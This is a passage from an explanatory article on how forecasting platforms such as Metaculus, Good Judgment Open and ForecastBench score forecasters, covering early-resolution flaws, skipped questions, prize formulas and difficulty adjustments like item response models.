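In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year and cannot happen later. A forecaster says p for two weeks and 0% for the remaining fifty. If the event happens, the question lasted only two weeks, so p was her forecast for its whole life and she scores (1 − p)². If it does not happen, p stood for 2 weeks out of 52, and she scores (2/52)p². Her expected score is

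0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

The best value of p is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. Raising her forecast from an honest 10% to 74%, a more than sevenfold exaggeration, cuts her expected score by two thirds, from 0.081 to 0.026. Comparing her with the crowd doesn't change this, because her choice of p doesn't affect the crowd's score.

The reason is that the first two weeks count fully if she turns out to be right to say Yes and count for almost nothing if she turns out to be wrong. More generally, let t be the chance that the event happens in an opening window, and let f be the window's share of the full period. If the event cannot happen later, the best report is

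t / (t + (1 − t)f).

As the window gets shorter, the best report approaches 100%, whatever t is. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They say she should report 99.86%, but they put 1 into the formula where 0.01 belongs. The correct answer is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/730), or about 88%, which is still far too high for an event with a 1% chance.

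The distortion is milder if the window is longer. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question and no chance in the second, the best opening forecast is 75%. Its expected score is 0.15, compared with 0.168 for the honest forecast of 60%.

This also matters for research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, partly by "extremizing" its combined forecasts (moving them closer to 0% or 100%). Sempere and Lawsen note that part of the benefit may have come from the scoring rule rather than better probabilities. They think the scoring rule's effect was probably small, and the project beat other teams by much more than the 10% to 20% they consider possible.

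Good Judgment said it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem with IARPA during the tournament, but the other participants voted against fixing it. The company also said the private platform its Superforecasters use has a proper rule.

It is harder to establish whether ordinary users exploit the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen show that the crowd's forecast began much too high and then fell on one question, which asked whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. They doubt that anyone did this deliberately. One chart isn't enough to tell whether a bad incentive raised the forecast or the crowd overestimated the chance of a resignation.

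### Counting the unused time

The remedy is to fix the weight of each day before anyone knows how long the question will last. If a one-year question ends after two weeks, those two weeks should count for 2/52 of a question whichever way it ended. The expected score in the example becomes

(2/52) × [0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²],

which is an ordinary expected Brier score multiplied by a constant, so the best report is 10% again.

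Metaculus does this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, a forecaster could forecast nearly 100% at the start, when the question can resolve only as Yes, and lower it towards the end.

Scoring days without a forecast as zero works only if zero is a neutral score. On Metaculus, zero means doing as well as the other forecasters (under the Peer score) or as well as saying 50% (under the Baseline score, which compares a forecast with pure chance). In a plain Brier average, zero is a perfect score, so giving it for missing days would make never forecasting the best strategy.

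People who correctly predict an early Yes are often disappointed by their score. In a Metaculus example, a forecaster joins a five-day question on day two and gets daily Baseline scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average 27. If the question had been scheduled for ten days but ended after five, the same forecasts would have earned 13. New users complained about such small scores often enough that the site added an explanation to its FAQ.

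Some question writers try to avoid the dilution by moving the closing date back after the fact. Metaculus accepts this only if the timing of the event gives no information about its outcome. A rocket's launch date hardly affects whether it reaches orbit, so a question about the launch's success can close retroactively just before liftoff. But a government usually calls a snap election when it expects to win, so the date is evidence about the result. Metaculus ignores retroactive closing clauses in such questions.

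### Early results that flatter optimists

Even with fair weights for each day, a record can mislead while some questions are still open. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes ten hypothetical questions that each run for up to five years. Each has a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and will otherwise resolve No after five years. An optimist predicts 99% on all ten. A week later, five have resolved Yes, and his Brier score on those five is 0.0001, while someone who correctly predicted 50% scores 0.25.

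The other five questions resolve five years later. Scored on his forecasts from the first week, the optimist now averages 0.49 over all ten questions, about twice as bad as the honest forecaster. By then he may have used his record to get a job, or stopped using the site.

Metaculus awards medals for fixed periods of one, two, five, ten or more years, and assigns each question to the shortest period that contains its opening and scheduled closing dates. A question that ends early stays in its original period. The optimist's five successes therefore count towards a five-year medal, along with his five failures, and not towards this year's medal. The rule protects only the medals, so a reader who averages the questions resolved so far will still overrate the optimist.

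At least one successful forecaster has said he thinks this way. Sempere and Lawsen quote a comment from someone in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, which used the same software as Good Judgment Open. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He wrote in about 2021 that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while a No would come so much later that he probably wouldn't care about the score by then.

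### Small updates and stale crowds

Under daily scoring, frequent updates don't earn points in themselves, because only the probability that stands each day matters. Suppose a forecaster should drop from 40% to 3% on day 91 but goes down in ten equal daily steps instead. If the answer is No, she averages 0.05 over those ten days, worse than the 0.0009 she would have averaged by dropping to 3% at once.

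Updating does improve a forecaster's score relative to other people's when they neglect to update. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening over 100 days, with the risk spread evenly. If it has not happened by day 50, the remaining chance is about 16%, and by day 90 it is 3.5%. A crowd that leaves its forecast at 30% is therefore too high by a growing margin. A forecaster can lower hers as time passes using only a formula, with no knowledge of the subject, and her expected gain over the crowd is 0.019 a day at the halfway point and 0.07 a day by day 90.

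Good Judgment Open allows a version of this that takes even less work. The consensus shown on a question's graph is the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, but the relative score compares each forecaster with the median of all standing forecasts, including those from people who stopped updating months ago. If the mean of the recent forecasts is 3% and the median of all of them is 10%, someone who copies the graph gains 0.0091 a day when the answer is No. GJ Open says the graph is not meant as a "number to beat", but after a real change in the odds it will often be more accurate than the median used for scoring.

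Large crowds do not seem to lag far behind the news. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forum post, tests whether a change in the crowd's forecast predicts another change in the same direction. On the questions with the most forecasts, the correlation between successive changes appeared to be about 0.1, so a ten-point rise would typically be followed by a further rise of about one point. Anticipating that extra point would barely improve a forecaster's Brier score. On questions with fewer forecasts, changes tended to reverse, which suggests that many of them were noise.

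Besides withdrawing forecasts automatically, Metaculus has tried to keep them up to date by making them easy to confirm. Its *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that enters a forecaster's existing probability again with a new date. The button also helps forecasters find the forecasts they have neglected.

### Hidden periods and spot scores

Copying the crowd is a good strategy even when the crowd is up to date. Suppose three people on Metaculus forecast 20%, 40% and 60%, and a fourth enters 40% because it is in the middle. Her Peer score is about +4 if the answer is No and +10 if it is Yes. Both scores are positive because, under the log score, people on the wrong side lose more than those on the right side gain.

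To make timing harder to exploit, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. It can also make the hidden period count for a fixed share of a question's coverage, such as 50% or 100%. At 50%, someone who waits for the crowd's forecast to appear can get at most half the coverage, however long the question stays open afterwards. Metaculus also hides early forecasts to keep the first few forecasters from influencing everyone else.

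A hidden period works only if the forecaster has no other crowd to copy. If a prediction market has a contract on the same event, she can enter its price as her forecast on the first day.

A spot score counts only the forecast standing at a single moment, usually when the crowd's forecast appears. Anyone without a forecast at that time has zero coverage. Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a question about a forecasting tournament, was open from June 23 to August 23, but its spot scoring time was June 28.

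Spot scores stop people from raising their scores with easy forecasts near the end, and nobody needs to keep updating for weeks to protect a score. Forecasters can still gain a little by waiting, since someone who enters on the fifth day has seen five days of news. The larger drawback is that forecasters have no reason to correct their forecasts after the spot time. On that question, nothing they learned in the last eight weeks could improve their scores. This drawback is acceptable in a contest meant to compare forecasters, but serious on a platform whose readers want a current probability.

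### Giving absent forecasters the worst score

Schuler and colleagues object to the participation rate because of its effect on bad forecasts. In their example, a question lasts two days and resolves Yes. One person gives Yes a 25% chance on both days, and another does so only on the second day. The first person's relative score is twice as bad, but they think he should rank higher because he made the same mistake with less information.

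Their alternative, the Quality Score, differs from an ordinary average of daily Brier scores in two ways. It weights day t by √t, so later errors count more than earlier ones, and it gives any day without a forecast the worst possible score, which is 1 on the scale used here. In the two-day example, the person who was wrong on both days scores 0.56 and the person who was wrong only on the second scores 0.74, which ranks them in the order the authors want.

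On longer questions, the penalty for absence outweighs accuracy. The table applies three rules to the 100-day question from the start of this section, where the crowd's forecast fell from 40% to 3% and the answer was No. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecaster | Profile Brier score | Relative score | Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the crowd throughout | 0.144 | 0 | 0.137 |
| Copies the crowd from day 91 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.855 |
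| Says 20% for 90 days, then 3% | 0.036 | −0.108 | 0.034 |
| Says 90% throughout | 0.81 | 0.666 | 0.81 |

Under the Quality Score, the latecomer does worse than someone who was confidently wrong for 100 days. The rule treats him the same whether he was gaming the profile score or joined the site on day 91. It also encourages people with no opinion to enter 50% on every question as soon as it opens, since that guarantees a score of 0.25 instead of 1 for each day. A crowd forecast made up of such placeholders would be less useful and easier to beat.

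As a milder way to fill the gaps, Sempere and Lawsen suggest assuming that an absent forecaster agreed with the crowd. The latecomer would then score 0.144, the same as the person who copied the crowd from the beginning.

The time weights also work against the goal of rewarding people who foresee outcomes sooner. The first 50 days of a 100-day question make up 36% of the score with square-root weights, compared with half with equal weights, so a forecaster who is right long before everyone else gets less credit.

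On a question with a fixed end date, the Quality Score is proper because the weights are known in advance and an honest forecast is best each day. But the formula divides by the weights of the days the question actually lasted, so a question that can close early has the flaw Sempere and Lawsen found. The square root makes this flaw worse. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening and can happen only in the first two weeks of a year. If the question runs to the end, those two weeks carry 3.8% of the weight under equal daily weights but only 0.8% under the Quality Score, and the best report rises from 74% to 93%. Dividing by the weights for the full scheduled period, and giving everyone a zero for the days after an early close, would bring the best report back to 10%.

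## How platforms changed their rules

Platforms also have to decide how to score a question that a forecaster never answers. If a platform leaves skipped questions out of her average, as Good Judgment Open does on its profiles, she can skip hard questions without hurting her score. Platforms have tried several other rules since 2011, and each changes which questions are worth skipping.

### Filling in the group's score

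The Good Judgment Project, which competed in IARPA's tournament from 2011 to 2015, gave people who skipped a question the average Brier score of the active forecasters in the same experimental group (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd prediction systems*). It scored the days before a person's first forecast in the same way, then averaged each person's scores over all the questions.

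At least one participant remembered the rule as giving people the group's median score on questions they skipped instead. He mentions it in *summary of my participation in the good judgment project*, a LessWrong discussion, replying to someone who had planned to game the scoring by picking questions with a reliable outcome. The plan could not have worked well, because participants still got a score for the questions they skipped.

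A little algebra shows what did work. Let B be a forecaster's score on a question she answers and M the score she would have received for skipping it. Over n questions, her average is

(average of M over all n questions) + (1/n) × (sum of B − M over the questions she answered).

Her choices don't affect the first term, so she should answer a question only if she expects to beat M. Answering an easy question on which she expects 0.0475 and the others average 0.05 helps her very little. Answering a hard question on which she expects 0.24 and the others average 0.30 helps her 24 times as much, although 0.24 would look poor on a profile.

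The rule also rewards people for answering many questions. Suppose a season has 100 questions and the group averages 0.20 on each. Someone who beats the group by 0.06 on 30 questions and skips the rest finishes with 0.182, which is worse than the 0.17 they would get by answering all 100 and beating the group by only 0.03.

The choice between the mean and the median matters when a few people are badly wrong. Suppose five people forecast 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%, and the answer is No. Their median score is 0.04, but the 90% forecast raises their mean score to 0.198. Someone who skipped the question would do as well as a typical forecaster under the median rule, but worse than four of the five who answered under the mean rule.

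Neither version gives weak forecasters a reason to take part. Someone who expects to do worse than the group on every question should skip them all, because she will then score level with the group and ahead of people who tried and did badly. The project partly offset this with gift certificates. Atanasov and colleagues report that everyone who made at least 25 forecasts received $150 in the first season and $250 in later ones. But each season had between 85 and 147 questions, so participants could earn the certificate and still skip most of them.

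### Adding up relative scores

Good Judgment Open, the public site that grew out of the project, groups its questions into themed contests called challenges. It ranks people by adding up their relative scores on all the questions in a challenge. A skipped question counts as zero, and GJ Open tells its users that they "aren't penalized for skipping a question".

A skipped question scores zero, which is also the median forecaster's score, so the ranking is the same as if the site had filled in the median score for each skipped question and taken an average. Forecasters again have a reason to answer only the questions on which they expect to beat the median.

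When a platform adds up relative scores, one large disagreement with the crowd can outweigh many small improvements. In Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge*, a winner named Marcos says that more than half of his overall relative score came from a question about the 2025 Booker Prize. He gave most of the six books in the running about a one-in-six chance because he thought the crowd was far too confident about some of them.

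Suppose the crowd gave one book a 50% chance of winning the prize and the other five 10% each. On the site's 0 to 2 scale, a forecaster who gave all six an equal chance would beat the crowd by 0.27 if the favorite lost, more than he would gain from a 0.05 lead on each of five questions. If the favorite won, he would do worse than the crowd by 0.53. He gains on average only if the favorite's true chance is below one in three, and nobody can tell whether it was from the result of one prize.

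### Points for volume

Metaculus originally ranked people by a running total of points, which were its main score until late 2023. It describes these points as a mixture of two comparisons, one with a fixed baseline and one with other forecasters. The formula was proper, but it gave people a reason to answer as many questions as possible.

Sempere and Lawsen observed in 2021 that forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of them, then in the site's top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by simply entering the crowd's median on every question. They did not test this guess. They also looked up leading forecasters' records, which advanced users could do by spending an on-site currency, and found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd's forecast.

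They saw some benefit in this, since newcomers who start from the crowd's forecast and adjust it slightly get a lot of practice, and their adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast. However, the points were a poor guide to accuracy, because a forecaster could earn a high total by making good forecasts or just by making many of them.

### Metaculus's 2023 redesign

In late 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with two leaderboards. It intended Baseline Accuracy for people who answer many questions and Peer Accuracy for people who research a few in depth.

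Baseline Accuracy is the sum of a forecaster's Baseline scores, which measure her against chance. On a yes/no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability she gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0, and a forecast of 80% earns +68 if right and −132 if wrong. According to Metaculus, the average score on yes/no questions was +13 as of November 2023. Someone with that average over 500 questions would have had about 6,500 points, more than the 6,000 of someone who averaged +30 over 200 questions.

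A well-informed forecaster never has a reason to skip a question under this rule, because her expected score is never below zero. But easy questions are worth far more than hard ones. If Ana and Boris both knew the true probabilities, but Ana forecast events with a 5% chance and Boris forecast events with a 40% chance, Ana would expect about 71 points per question and Boris about 3. He would have to answer around 25 questions to match one of hers. A forecaster with limited time can therefore still climb the leaderboard by choosing questions whose answers are nearly certain.

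Peer Accuracy accounts for question difficulty by using the Peer score, which replaced an older relative score that compared forecasters with the Community Prediction, the site's combined forecast. Metaculus explains that the Community Prediction was so hard to beat that most people had negative scores, which many found demoralizing. Peer scores on each question average zero, so many more people can have a positive record. Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea.

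The designers then had to combine each forecaster's Peer scores into a single number, and they tried three methods on the site's existing records. They first tried a plain average, but the forecasters at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky.

Next, the designers required at least 30 questions. Everyone at the top had then answered between 30 and 40. When the designers raised or lowered the minimum, the leaders had always answered between 1 and 20 questions more than it. The designers also disliked that someone who fell one question short would be left out.

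Averages behave this way because luck cancels out less in a short record. Suppose 1,000 people have no skill, and their Peer scores on individual questions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 50. If each answers four questions, the standard deviation of their averages is 50/√4 = 25, and the luckiest person can expect an average of about +81, assuming the averages follow a normal distribution. On the same assumption, the luckiest can expect about +30 after 30 questions and about +16 after 100. A threshold removes the shortest records, but luck still affects the records just above it more than the longer ones.

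Some of the leaders may also have stopped forecasting on purpose. A forecaster who is averaging +30 after 31 questions has little to gain from a 32nd, since her luck will probably not last.

Under the third method, if someone had answered fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus added enough imaginary ones, each scored zero, to bring the total to 40. Someone who scored +60 on each of five questions had 300 points, which the site divided by 40 to give 7.5, while someone who averaged +20 over 40 real questions kept that average. This removed the hard cut-off, and a few lucky answers were no longer enough to reach the top.

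Researchers correct for short records in a similar way. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, gives an average score to every question a person did not attempt. This pulls the scores of people who answered few questions towards zero, so their records don't look artificially extreme. Metaculus added zeros only to records with fewer than 40 questions, so a person with limited time could rank well without answering everything on the site.

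The incentive also changes at 40 questions. Up to that point the divisor is fixed at 40, so any question with a positive expected score helps. A forecaster with 20 questions at +20 each has a score of 10, and another question at +5 raises it to about 10.1. Once she has 40 questions at +20 each, the same +5 lowers her score from 20 to about 19.6.

### Dividing by coverage

Metaculus described another fault of the plain average in the same document that explained the redesign. Days without a forecast count as zero, so someone who joins halfway through and beats the others by 20 points from then on gets only +10 for the question. If she already has 40 questions at +20, her average falls to 810/41 = 19.76, even though she did as well as usual while she took part. Her average would have been higher if she had skipped any question that had been open for a while.

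In 2024, Metaculus began dividing a forecaster's total Peer score by her total coverage instead of by the number of questions. A question now counts as half a question if her forecast stood for half its lifetime. A forecaster who joins one question halfway through, and has a total Peer score of 810 and a total coverage of 40.5, therefore averages 810/40.5 = 20, and joining late no longer lowers her average. The medals FAQ still uses this rule for rankings, and treats any total coverage below 30 as 30.

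The floor of 30 serves the same purpose as the earlier imaginary questions. Someone who forecasts on 20 questions for their full lifetimes has a total coverage of 20, and someone who forecasts on 50 questions for half their lifetimes has 25, but the site divides both people's total scores by 30. Short records with positive totals score higher under the new floor than under the old one. Five full-length questions at +60 each now give 300/30 = 10 instead of 7.5.

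Dividing by coverage solves the late-entry problem but rewards leaving early, as the previous section described. Experienced forecasters also still have a reason to skip any question on which they expect to do worse than usual.

### Averages and sums

That last problem, the subject of Sempere and Lawsen's third theorem, affects every average score. Summing scores creates the opposite incentive, because any positive advantage increases the total and a forecaster therefore gains by answering every question on which she can do even slightly better than the others.

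The table shows how five imaginary forecasters would rank under four ways of combining Peer scores. They all forecast on their questions from start to finish, except that the third forecaster entered one question halfway through.

| Questions answered and typical Peer score | Sum | Plain average | Zeros added up to 40 questions | Divided by coverage, floor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at +60 | 300 | 60 | 7.5 | 10 |
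| 31 at +25 | 775 | 25 | 19.4 | 25 |
| 40 at +20, and one more entered halfway | 810 | 19.76 | 19.76 | 20 |
| 100 at +20 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 500 at +5 | 2,500 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last forecaster has the best sum but the worst average, and she also ranks lowest under the coverage and padding rules. She may know nothing about the questions, because copying the crowd often earns a small positive Peer score. Metaculus explains that a combined forecast is less noisy than most of the individual forecasts in it, so it usually beats their average score.

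Sempere and Lawsen prove a version of this for the Brier score in their fourth theorem. If a forecaster is scored relative to the average of other people's scores, she should enter the average of their forecasts on a question she knows nothing about instead of leaving it blank. The proof relies on the Brier score being convex, which means that the score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores.

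On a yes/no question, the average squared error of a set of forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so someone who copies the mean beats the others' average score by exactly the variance. Suppose three people forecast 10%, 20% and 60%, and a fourth copies their mean of 30%. If the answer is No, the three have an average squared error of 0.137 and she has 0.09. If it is Yes, they average 0.537 and she has 0.49. Either way, she gains 0.047, the variance of the three forecasts. If the three agree, the variance is zero and she gains nothing.

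The theorem does not quite apply to Good Judgment Open, which compares people with the median score. A forecaster there who always matches the median forecast gets zero, the same as for skipping the question. If she enters the mean of 30% in the example, when the median forecast is 20%, she gains on average only if the true probability is above 25%. The theorem fits the Good Judgment Project better, since the project filled in the mean score for skipped questions. But a forecaster has to see other people's forecasts to copy them, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion said he couldn't see them in real time.

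Sempere and Lawsen warn that copying the crowd's forecast makes it slower to react to news. People who copy the crowd on hundreds of questions are unlikely to keep updating their forecasts. Their old forecasts stay in the average and dilute newer ones from people who have learned something.

Copying matters less when a leaderboard uses an average, since someone who earns +5 on every question will never catch a forecaster who averages +20. Platforms therefore have to choose between averages, which discourage useful answers, and totals, which reward copying. Metaculus publishes both kinds of leaderboard and says it doesn't believe a single perfect measure exists.

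Metaculus has also considered letting forecasters choose which questions count towards their Peer Accuracy. They would have to decide before their first forecast on a question and could not change their minds later. The aim was to let people protecting a high average still contribute forecasts on other questions. The current ranking covers all of a person's questions in the period, so the option is not in use.

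The proposal would have prevented forecasters from dropping questions after seeing how they turned out, but it would also have officially allowed them to choose favorable questions. Readers would have learned how well a forecaster does on the questions she is most confident about, which is useful as long as they don't mistake it for her overall accuracy.

### Squared prizes

The choice of rule matters more when prize money is at stake. In its older tournaments, Metaculus added up each person's relative scores, raised e to the power of that sum, and multiplied the result by the person's coverage. Prizes were proportional to the final number. Someone who copied the crowd's median throughout added nothing to the forecast, but their scores summed to about zero and e⁰ is 1, so they still received a share of the money.

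The squared prizes mentioned earlier replaced this formula in March 2024. Metaculus now adds up each entrant's Peer scores, with zero for skipped questions, and squares the total. Squaring gives forecasters a strong reason to answer every question and to start early. If two people are equally good, but one answers all the questions and the other only half, the second gets half as many points and a quarter as much money as the first.

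Squaring also makes copying less profitable. Over 50 questions, a copier who earns 5 points per question has 250 points, and an expert who earns 20 per question has 1,000. The copier would receive a quarter as much as the expert if prizes were proportional to points, but receives only a sixteenth as much when points are squared.

However, squaring rewards risk. A forecaster who is certain to finish with 100 points has a squared score of 10,000. If she instead gambles and is equally likely to finish with 50 or 150 points, her expected total is still 100, but her expected squared score is 12,500. She might therefore do better in a short tournament by exaggerating her forecasts. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck on any one question then hardly affects the total.

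Sempere and Lawsen studied a similar temptation in simulated tournaments that paid only the top places. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others on five questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast, and 17.3% when she distorted two. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped her much less. Squared prizes should create a weaker temptation, because people outside the top places also get paid. But in tournaments ending after June 1, 2025, Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50 and gives that money to higher scorers, which makes a bold strategy slightly more attractive.

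Related questions make it easier to gamble. Metaculus gives the example of asking which of 15 countries will confirm cases of a new strain of mpox. Either the disease spreads and many of the answers are Yes, or it stays contained and most are No, so a forecaster who answers all 15 is largely making one prediction 15 times. To limit this, Metaculus proposed reducing the weight of each question in a group of N logically related ones to log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three such questions together count as 1.5, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. For questions that are merely similar, like those about mpox, the organizers have to use their judgment.

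### Giving everyone the same questions

Sempere and Lawsen's most direct remedy is to require every forecaster to answer every question. Nobody can then choose easy ones, so even a plain Brier average is a fair comparison. But volunteers may give up when faced with 100 compulsory questions, or enter 50% wherever they have no opinion.

Paying forecasters to answer a set list of questions helps prevent selective choice. For a 2024 contest between AI forecasting bots and people, Metaculus paid ten professional forecasters to answer 100 of the more than 300 questions given to the bots. Each question stayed open to the bots for 24 hours, and only the last forecast counted. The organizers hid the forecasts while each question was open so that neither side could copy the other, and they favored questions that did not appear on other forecasting sites.

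Software can answer far more questions than a person can, so it is easier to require every program to answer the same set. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, gives language models 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions, which is meant to be impractical by hand. The organizers fill in any forecasts a model omits, using the crowd's forecast for questions taken from prediction markets and 50% for questions generated from datasets.

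The organizers accept that giving a model the crowd's forecast on market questions it skips may seem too generous. They chose this rule so that models that copied forecasts from the market websites would have no advantage over those that did not. However, a model that forecasts worse than the crowd would score better by skipping every market question. *ForecastBench* reports that the top models answer every question, so the rule has not affected their scores.

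A ranking can change if forecasters' question sets differ by even a few questions. In the Metaculus contest, some questions went only to the bots, and the organizers compared each bot with the professionals on the questions both had answered. As of September 2024, a bot called mf-bot-3 came first in this comparison but 40th among the bots on all the questions they received. Part of the reason was a single question about a music award. The bot lost 383 points because it gave 1% to an event that happened, while the median bot gave 62%. The professionals had not received that question, so it didn't count in the comparison with them.

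Metaculus attributed most of the difference between the two rankings to chance. After adjusting for related questions, a bot that had answered everything so far shared only about 47 questions with the professionals, too few to show whether mf-bot-3 was better or worse than they were. A shared set of questions stops selection from distorting the comparison, but the set has to be large enough for luck to even out.

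Someone still has to choose a contest's questions. A contest made up mostly of near-certain events will give everyone a good Brier score, and one about elections will favor people who follow politics. Forecasters can also choose which contests to enter, so someone who is good only at forecasting elections can build an excellent record by entering only election contests.

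## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

When forecasters have answered different questions, statisticians can estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores for it. Suppose Clara has an average Brier score of 0.05 on questions where the average forecaster scores 0.06, and David averages 0.20 on questions where the average forecaster scores 0.26. Clara has the better (lower) raw score, but she beat the average by only 0.01 per question, while David beat it by 0.06, so David ranks higher after the adjustment.

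### Ability plus difficulty

The simplest model treats each score as the sum of a question's difficulty, a forecaster's ability and luck. The score of forecaster i on question j is

s_ij = d_j + a_i + e_ij,

where d_j is the average forecaster's expected score on the question, a_i is how far forecaster i tends to be above or below that (negative for a good forecaster), and e_ij is luck.

If everyone answers every question, d_j is just the average score on question j. Otherwise the average also depends on who answered. In this example, only Sam answered both questions:

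| Forecaster | Score on question X | Score on question Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.10 | |
| Sam | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Tom | | 0.30 |

Judging by Sam's scores, Y was harder than X by 0.05. Tom's 0.30 on Y is therefore equivalent to 0.25 on X, which is 0.15 worse than Ruth's score, so the two can be compared even though they never answered the same question. Subtracting each question's average score would put them only 0.075 apart, because Ruth's good score makes X look easy and Tom's bad score makes Y look hard. Metaculus's Peer score, which compares people only with others on the same question, has the same weakness. Luck could easily explain all these differences when there are only two questions, so real estimates need many more questions.

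Question difficulty can affect scores far more than forecasting ability does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven AI models and attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. According to the paper, seven models are too few to measure the 0.5% figure well, and the result may not hold for other leaderboards.

### Different adjustments, different winners

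Researchers adjust for difficulty in several ways. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, subtracts the average Brier score on each question from the forecaster's score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* subtracts the score that the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts would receive, which also adjusts for questions getting easier over time. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on the question and divides the result by the standard deviation of those scores.

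These methods can rank the same people differently. Suppose the standard deviation of people's scores is 0.01 on Clara's questions and 0.10 on David's.

| Measure (lower is better) | Clara | David | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.05 | 0.20 | Clara |
| Difference from the average forecaster | −0.01 | −0.06 | David |
| Ratio to the average forecaster | 0.83 | 0.77 | David |
| Difference in standard deviations | −1.0 | −0.6 | Clara |

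Subtraction favors David partly because his questions left more room for improvement. Suppose Clara's events each had a 5% chance of happening and David's each had a 20% chance. A perfectly informed forecaster would expect to score 0.0475 on Clara's questions, so Clara could have beaten the others by at most 0.0125, and she beat them by 0.01. On David's questions, a perfectly informed forecaster would expect to score 0.16 and beat the others by 0.10, while David beat them by 0.06. Clara's forecasts were typically 5 percentage points from the true probability, and David's were 20 percentage points away. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so an analyst has to choose an adjustment without measuring these errors.

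### Item response models

Item response models were developed for school tests, to compare students who had answered different questions. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a student's chance p of answering correctly depends on her ability θ minus the question's difficulty δ:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ.

If her ability equals the difficulty, she has a 50% chance. If her ability is one unit higher, she has a 73% chance, and if it is two units higher, she has an 88% chance.

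Many versions also estimate how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives the example of a very easy math problem. It can help distinguish between weak students, but not between students of moderate and high ability, because nearly all of them will get it right.

Forecasters state probabilities instead of giving right or wrong answers, so Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted the method. They took the probability each person gave to the outcome that occurred and converted it to a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Their model is

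converted forecast = easiness of the question at that time + λ × ability + luck.

The number λ, which differs between questions, measures how much ability helps. Suppose an average forecaster gives 60% to the outcome that occurs. The model predicts that someone one standard deviation better will give it 77% if λ is 0.5, but only 64% if λ is 0.1. If luck matters equally on two such questions, a good forecast on the one with the higher λ is stronger evidence of ability.

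A question's easiness changes as its end approaches, so the model penalizes an early bad forecast less than a late one. Merkle and colleagues estimated that all but one of their questions became easier over time.

They tested the model on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2013. They removed 30% of the forecasts, fitted the model to the rest and used it to predict the ones they had removed. The model explained 43% of the variation in those forecasts, compared with about 15% for a model that used only the question and about 5% for one that used only the forecaster.

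A second test compared estimates of people's ability based on ten forecasts each with estimates based on 66 new forecasts. The correlation was 0.48 for plain Brier scores, 0.59 for Brier scores standardized within each question, and 0.73 for the item response model.

Those correlations show that the model's estimates are consistent, but not necessarily that they are more accurate, because each measure was used to predict only itself. A person's habits can make a measure consistent, and this model gives a lot of credit for the habit of making extreme forecasts. *An IRT forecasting model linking proper scoring rules to item response theory* provides better evidence. It finds that ability estimates from the first three years of the Good Judgment Project predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth year better than their earlier Brier scores did.

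Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their ability estimate is not a proper score. If the question parameters are fixed, the estimate rises with a weighted sum of the converted forecasts. Let z(p) be the converted value of p, so that z(1 − p) = −z(p). A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and states p can expect

0.8 × z(p) − 0.2 × z(p) = 0.6 × z(p).

This keeps growing as p approaches 100%, so she would do best to claim near certainty. In Merkle and colleagues' data, the person with the highest ability estimate made extreme forecasts and was often exactly right on the hardest questions, while the person with the best Brier score avoided extreme errors. Merkle and colleagues liked that their model rewarded risk-taking, but a platform that announced it would base prizes on the model would be paying people to exaggerate.

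The model is safer as a research tool, applied to forecasts that people made under a proper scoring rule. Schuler and colleagues also recommend item response models for research, and extend these models to people who update their forecast on the same question several times.

### Adjusting AI models' scores on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the test of AI forecasting, used a simpler adjustment for its official leaderboard until March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The formula is

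adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty.

For questions generated from datasets, the organizers estimate difficulty from the scores of all systems on the leaderboard. If the average difficulty is 0.16, Clara's adjusted score is 0.05 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.15 and David's is 0.20 − 0.26 + 0.16 = 0.10. An adjusted score can be negative, since a perfect forecast on a question with a difficulty of 0.26 scores −0.10.

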